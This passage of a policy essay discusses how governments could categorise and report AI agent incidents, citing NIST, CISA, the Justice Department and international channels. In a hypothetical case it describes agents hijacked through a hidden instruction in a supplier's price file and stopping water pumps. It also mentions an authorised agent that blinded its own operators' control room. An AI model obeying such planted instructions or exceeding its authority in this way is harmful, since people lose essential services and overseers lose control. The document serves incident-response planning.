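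The definition sensibly does not depend on the agent's own intent. It should also work fairly well for a developer with complete logs of its own tests. The electricity company would find it harder to apply, because it would first have to rule out a hidden instruction in everything its agent had read. Waiting until it was sure could make its report weeks late. The agencies could prevent this by accepting reports of suspected control incidents and reclassifying them later.

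Prosecutors and diplomats still need to know about intent, so a record should have an entry for it. Officials should be able to leave that entry blank while they respond.

### Few categories or precise ones

Officials can learn a short list of categories quickly, but a short list may group cases that need different treatment. For example, NIST's proposal at the May 2026 workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), suggested two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", somebody attacks an AI system, such as by prompt injection or by stealing the model. In an "AI-induced incident", the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm.

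Almost anyone could choose between the two categories, at least in simple cases. But the second category includes a state that uses AI accounts to run cyber operations, a person who uses a model to help build a bioweapon, and a model that hallucinates. Counterintelligence officers would handle the first of these cases, and an engineer would handle the last. At the other extreme, a catalogue such as ATT&CK describes individual techniques in such detail that only trained analysts can use it, and they need evidence that may take weeks to collect.

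A two-level scheme avoids some of this conflict. The official on duty chooses a broad category, and an investigator adds the precise one later. Countries that want to compare incidents could start with only the broad categories. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he suggested that participating countries first agree on a common set of categories and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely.

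### Exclusive boxes or several tags

Putting each incident in exactly one category makes the totals add up, but many incidents have more than one important feature. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) draws on eight years of running the AI Incident Database to argue that misuse of a hosted model is also a security incident if the model's safeguards should have blocked the request. GTG-1002's campaign would then count as both misuse and a security incident. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, observes that AI can have different roles in an incident. It can be the target, or it can deceive people on behalf of an attacker or a defender.

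Combining every feature into a single set of boxes soon becomes unmanageable. With four mechanisms, five kinds of actor and five levels of severity, there would be

4 × 5 × 5 = 100 boxes

Combining three sets of 4, 5 and 5 categories produces 100 boxes. Some are impossible, since agent failure has no attacker, but a country that recorded 60 incidents a year would still have many boxes with one case or none. Recording the categories as separate tags captures the same information with only 14 labels.

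Tags can also lead to double counting. If ten incidents carry 14 mechanism tags between them, a minister who adds up the tags will report 14 incidents. Officials can avoid this with the remedy suggested earlier for the Five Eyes categories, which is to assign each incident a single mechanism for the national count and tag everything else freely, including the sector and the role that AI played.

### Stable categories and changing technology

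A government can compare one year with the next only if the categories stay the same. If officials redefined "hijacking" every six months, an apparent rise in hijackings might come entirely from the new wording. NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, has been very stable. According to Nelson's history, it was published in 2004 and revised in 2012 and 2025. But a 13-year gap would be far too long for a list of things that agents can do.

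Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"*, also list stability and the need for a consistent taxonomy of AI among the main topics discussed when NIST consulted people about its profile for cyber security and AI.

Politics can change official vocabulary faster than technology does. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in official communications where the law permits, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An analyst who searches federal records for "AI incident" may now miss those labelled "SI control incident". The order also calls for a federal definition of "super intelligence", as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI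 power move* reports, so the term's scope could change again.

Some boundaries are also secret. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, led to a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify. An official at a water regulator couldn't apply such a category without asking the NSA. But the regulator can record the model's name and version, and someone with access to the benchmark can work out its status later.

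A technique that an agent used in 2026 may be obsolete by 2028, but people will still want to know what it damaged. The dimensions of a typology (effect, target, mechanism, actor and so on) should therefore change very rarely, while the lists of values under them can change on a fixed date each year. Each record should identify the version of the list that officials used, and every new version should come with a table that matches old labels to new ones.

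### Should agent incidents be separate from cyber security?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners treat agent security as part of cyber security because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so proven measures such as access control, monitoring and incident response apply to them. Treating it as a new discipline would mean reinventing many of these measures. But the agencies acknowledge that controls designed for people don't always work for autonomous agents.

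In early 2026 CAISI asked for advice on agent security, and several of the submissions fall between treating it as fully part of existing cyber security and treating it as a separate discipline. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposes starting from existing American cyber security standards and fixing their gaps. One gap is in NIST's catalogue of security controls, which assumes that an organisation can log every action and attribute it to a specific user. That becomes difficult when agents create other agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, agrees that many of the questions are old. It adds that ordinary software follows instructions while agents choose their own actions, so an organisation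 has to trust an agent's judgement as well as its code.

The best argument for a separate category is that the federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI this, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in the definition, but the difficulty is real. Raunak and Cihon's working definition for attacks on AI requires an event that endangers a system "without lawful authority", and the electricity company had authorised its agent to disconnect any segment. A lawyer might reply that nobody had authorised it to blind the control room, but the company shouldn't need a legal opinion before it reports the event.

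Siskind and colleagues think most agent failures happen because somebody gave the agent authority it should never have had. They want security designers to start with the outcomes an organisation can't accept and work backwards to how they could happen. The method comes from Idaho National Laboratory and applies equally to attacks, mistakes and bad settings. It therefore supports planning prevention for all three together, even if the incidents need different labels afterwards.

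Integration also helps at the start of an incident, when a hijacked agent and a failing one can look the same. With two separate hotlines, the victim would have to decide which problem it had before it could tell. A single cyber security team can take the first report, provided that it knows how agents differ from other software. For example, isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services, so the team may also have to cancel the agent's passwords and keys.

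On balance, governments should have one place to report incidents and one set of security controls, and should record agent failure as its own category. NIST is moving in roughly this direction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering a Part A for cyber security incidents that involve AI and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Without Part B, the guide would leave out incidents such as the electricity company's blackout of its own screens.

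### Who was responsible in late 2026

Several American bodies shared responsibility for agent incidents by the end of 2026. Each would need something different from a common set of categories.

| Body | Role | Categories it would need |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Receives cyber incident reports that the law requires | Effect, target, sector, whether the incident is spreading |
| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Receive voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses | Model and version, agent's permissions, which safeguard failed |
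| Justice Department task force | Coordinates criminal and civil cases | Actor, intent, confidence in the evidence |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy | Mechanism and severity, counted in the same way by every agency |
| US-China incident channel | Exchanges warnings between governments | Effect, spread, whether the agent is still running |

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that, under the October practices, organisations send legally required reports to CISA and can voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA's centre. A company with a serious incident might therefore report to three bodies. If all three requested the same basic facts in the same words, the company could fill in one form and copy those answers into the others.

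The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and the TechRadar article objects that this leaves out the victims. Hugging Face and the Australian agency behind the Medicare portal were not running tests when other people's agents broke into their systems. The author's company sells security products, but the criticism is fair. A shared form that both victims and developers could use would partly address it.

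The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the memorandum that created it focuses on misuse by foreign states, transnational criminals, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that the FBI and the department's National Security Division are members. When the task force asks, prosecutors notify it as they open an investigation and before they bring charges, though they can skip this in an emergency.

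That remit clearly covers misuse and criminal hijacking, but it is less clear whether it covers agent failure. The task force also coordinates civil cases, so it might act when a developer has been careless, but only if the developer had broken a law. Prosecutors would need to see a case before its mechanism was known, because evidence of a crime may disappear if nobody saves it in the first few days.

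The White House's Super Intelligence Force has a wider role. It coordinates other agencies and isn't a regulator. President Trump announced it on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. STL.News, citing Reuters, says that the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and that it should also examine how organisations currently report AI incidents.

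A category is of little use to a government if companies are afraid to report anything that fits it. When the task force discussed reporting again on 12 November, its members talked about national standards for developers' incident reports and how to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

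The US government has had trouble with this before. In December 2025, two senators asked the National Cyber Director when Anthropic had told the government about GTG-1002's campaign and which agencies were investigating it, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Sound Alarm After First AI-Driven Cyberattack Hits 30 Targets*. A shared record naming the lead body would have answered the second question. Other countries have gaps too, including Australia, where researchers found no regulator responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI.

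Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Participants in all four runs of RAND's exercise had wanted such a channel in place before a crisis. Neither government is likely to admit through it that it ordered an attack, or to give the other evidence about its own hackers. The most useful shared categories would therefore be those both sides can fill in without assigning blame, such as which systems an agent has reached, how fast it is spreading and whether anyone can stop it. A state could also say "not ours" or "not known", though the other side would have to decide whether to believe it.

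### From first report to final record

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal reports to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information. The procedure below covers formal reports, but officials can send a warning without waiting for a final classification.

1. **Record the early facts.** Enter the effect, the targets and the speed. Give separate times for when the event began and when somebody noticed it.
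2. **Act on what is already clear.** Help the victims, cut off the agent's access, and save its logs, instructions and settings before anyone restarts it.
3. **Add provisional tags.** The mechanism begins as "undetermined" and the actor as "unknown". Any later entry needs a date, a level of confidence and the name of whoever made the judgement.
4. **Choose a lead body from the effect and the target.** Tell any other body that may need the evidence.
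5. **Review the tags on fixed dates,** such as after one day, one week and one month, and whenever important evidence arrives. Keep the old entries.
6. **Change the lead only when necessary.** A new tag should bring in another body if the case now needs powers that the lead doesn't have.
7. **Close the case with one mechanism for the national count.** "Undetermined" is an acceptable answer.

In a hypothetical American case, a water company uses an AI agent to run its pumps when electricity is cheap. At 03:10 one Monday, pumps stop at three stations. About 40,000 homes lose water pressure and a hospital switches to its reserve tanks. Staff restart the pumps by hand within an hour, suspend the agent and revoke its access keys.

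| When | What officials learn | Mechanism | Actor | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 05:00 | The agent's account sent all three commands within two minutes | Undetermined | Unknown | CISA, with the water sector's agency |
| Monday, 18:00 | The agent's notes say it stopped the pumps to save money | Agent failure, low confidence | None, low confidence | No change; CAISSI informed |
| Wednesday | A second water company reports the same failure, and both agents had read a supplier's price file with a hidden instruction to stop the pumps | Hijacking, high confidence | Unknown | CISA; FBI joins |
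| Three weeks later | Investigators link the altered file to a gang that has tried to extort money from the supplier | Hijacking, high confidence | Criminal group, moderate confidence | CISA for repairs, Justice Department for prosecution |

Monday evening's classification was wrong, but it did little damage because nobody closed the case. CISA had already asked other water companies that morning to report any unexplained pump commands, and that was how it learned about the second company. If officials had accepted the agent's notes and blamed the event on one company's badly designed goal, they would have had no reason to look at the supplier's file.

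The final record lists one hijacking that affected two companies, with tags for excessive permissions and loss of water pressure. It also keeps Monday's mistaken label, "agent failure". After a few dozen cases, officials could check how often that first-day label later changes to "hijacking". If it changed in a third of cases, they would know to warn other companies on the first day, whatever the agent's notes said.
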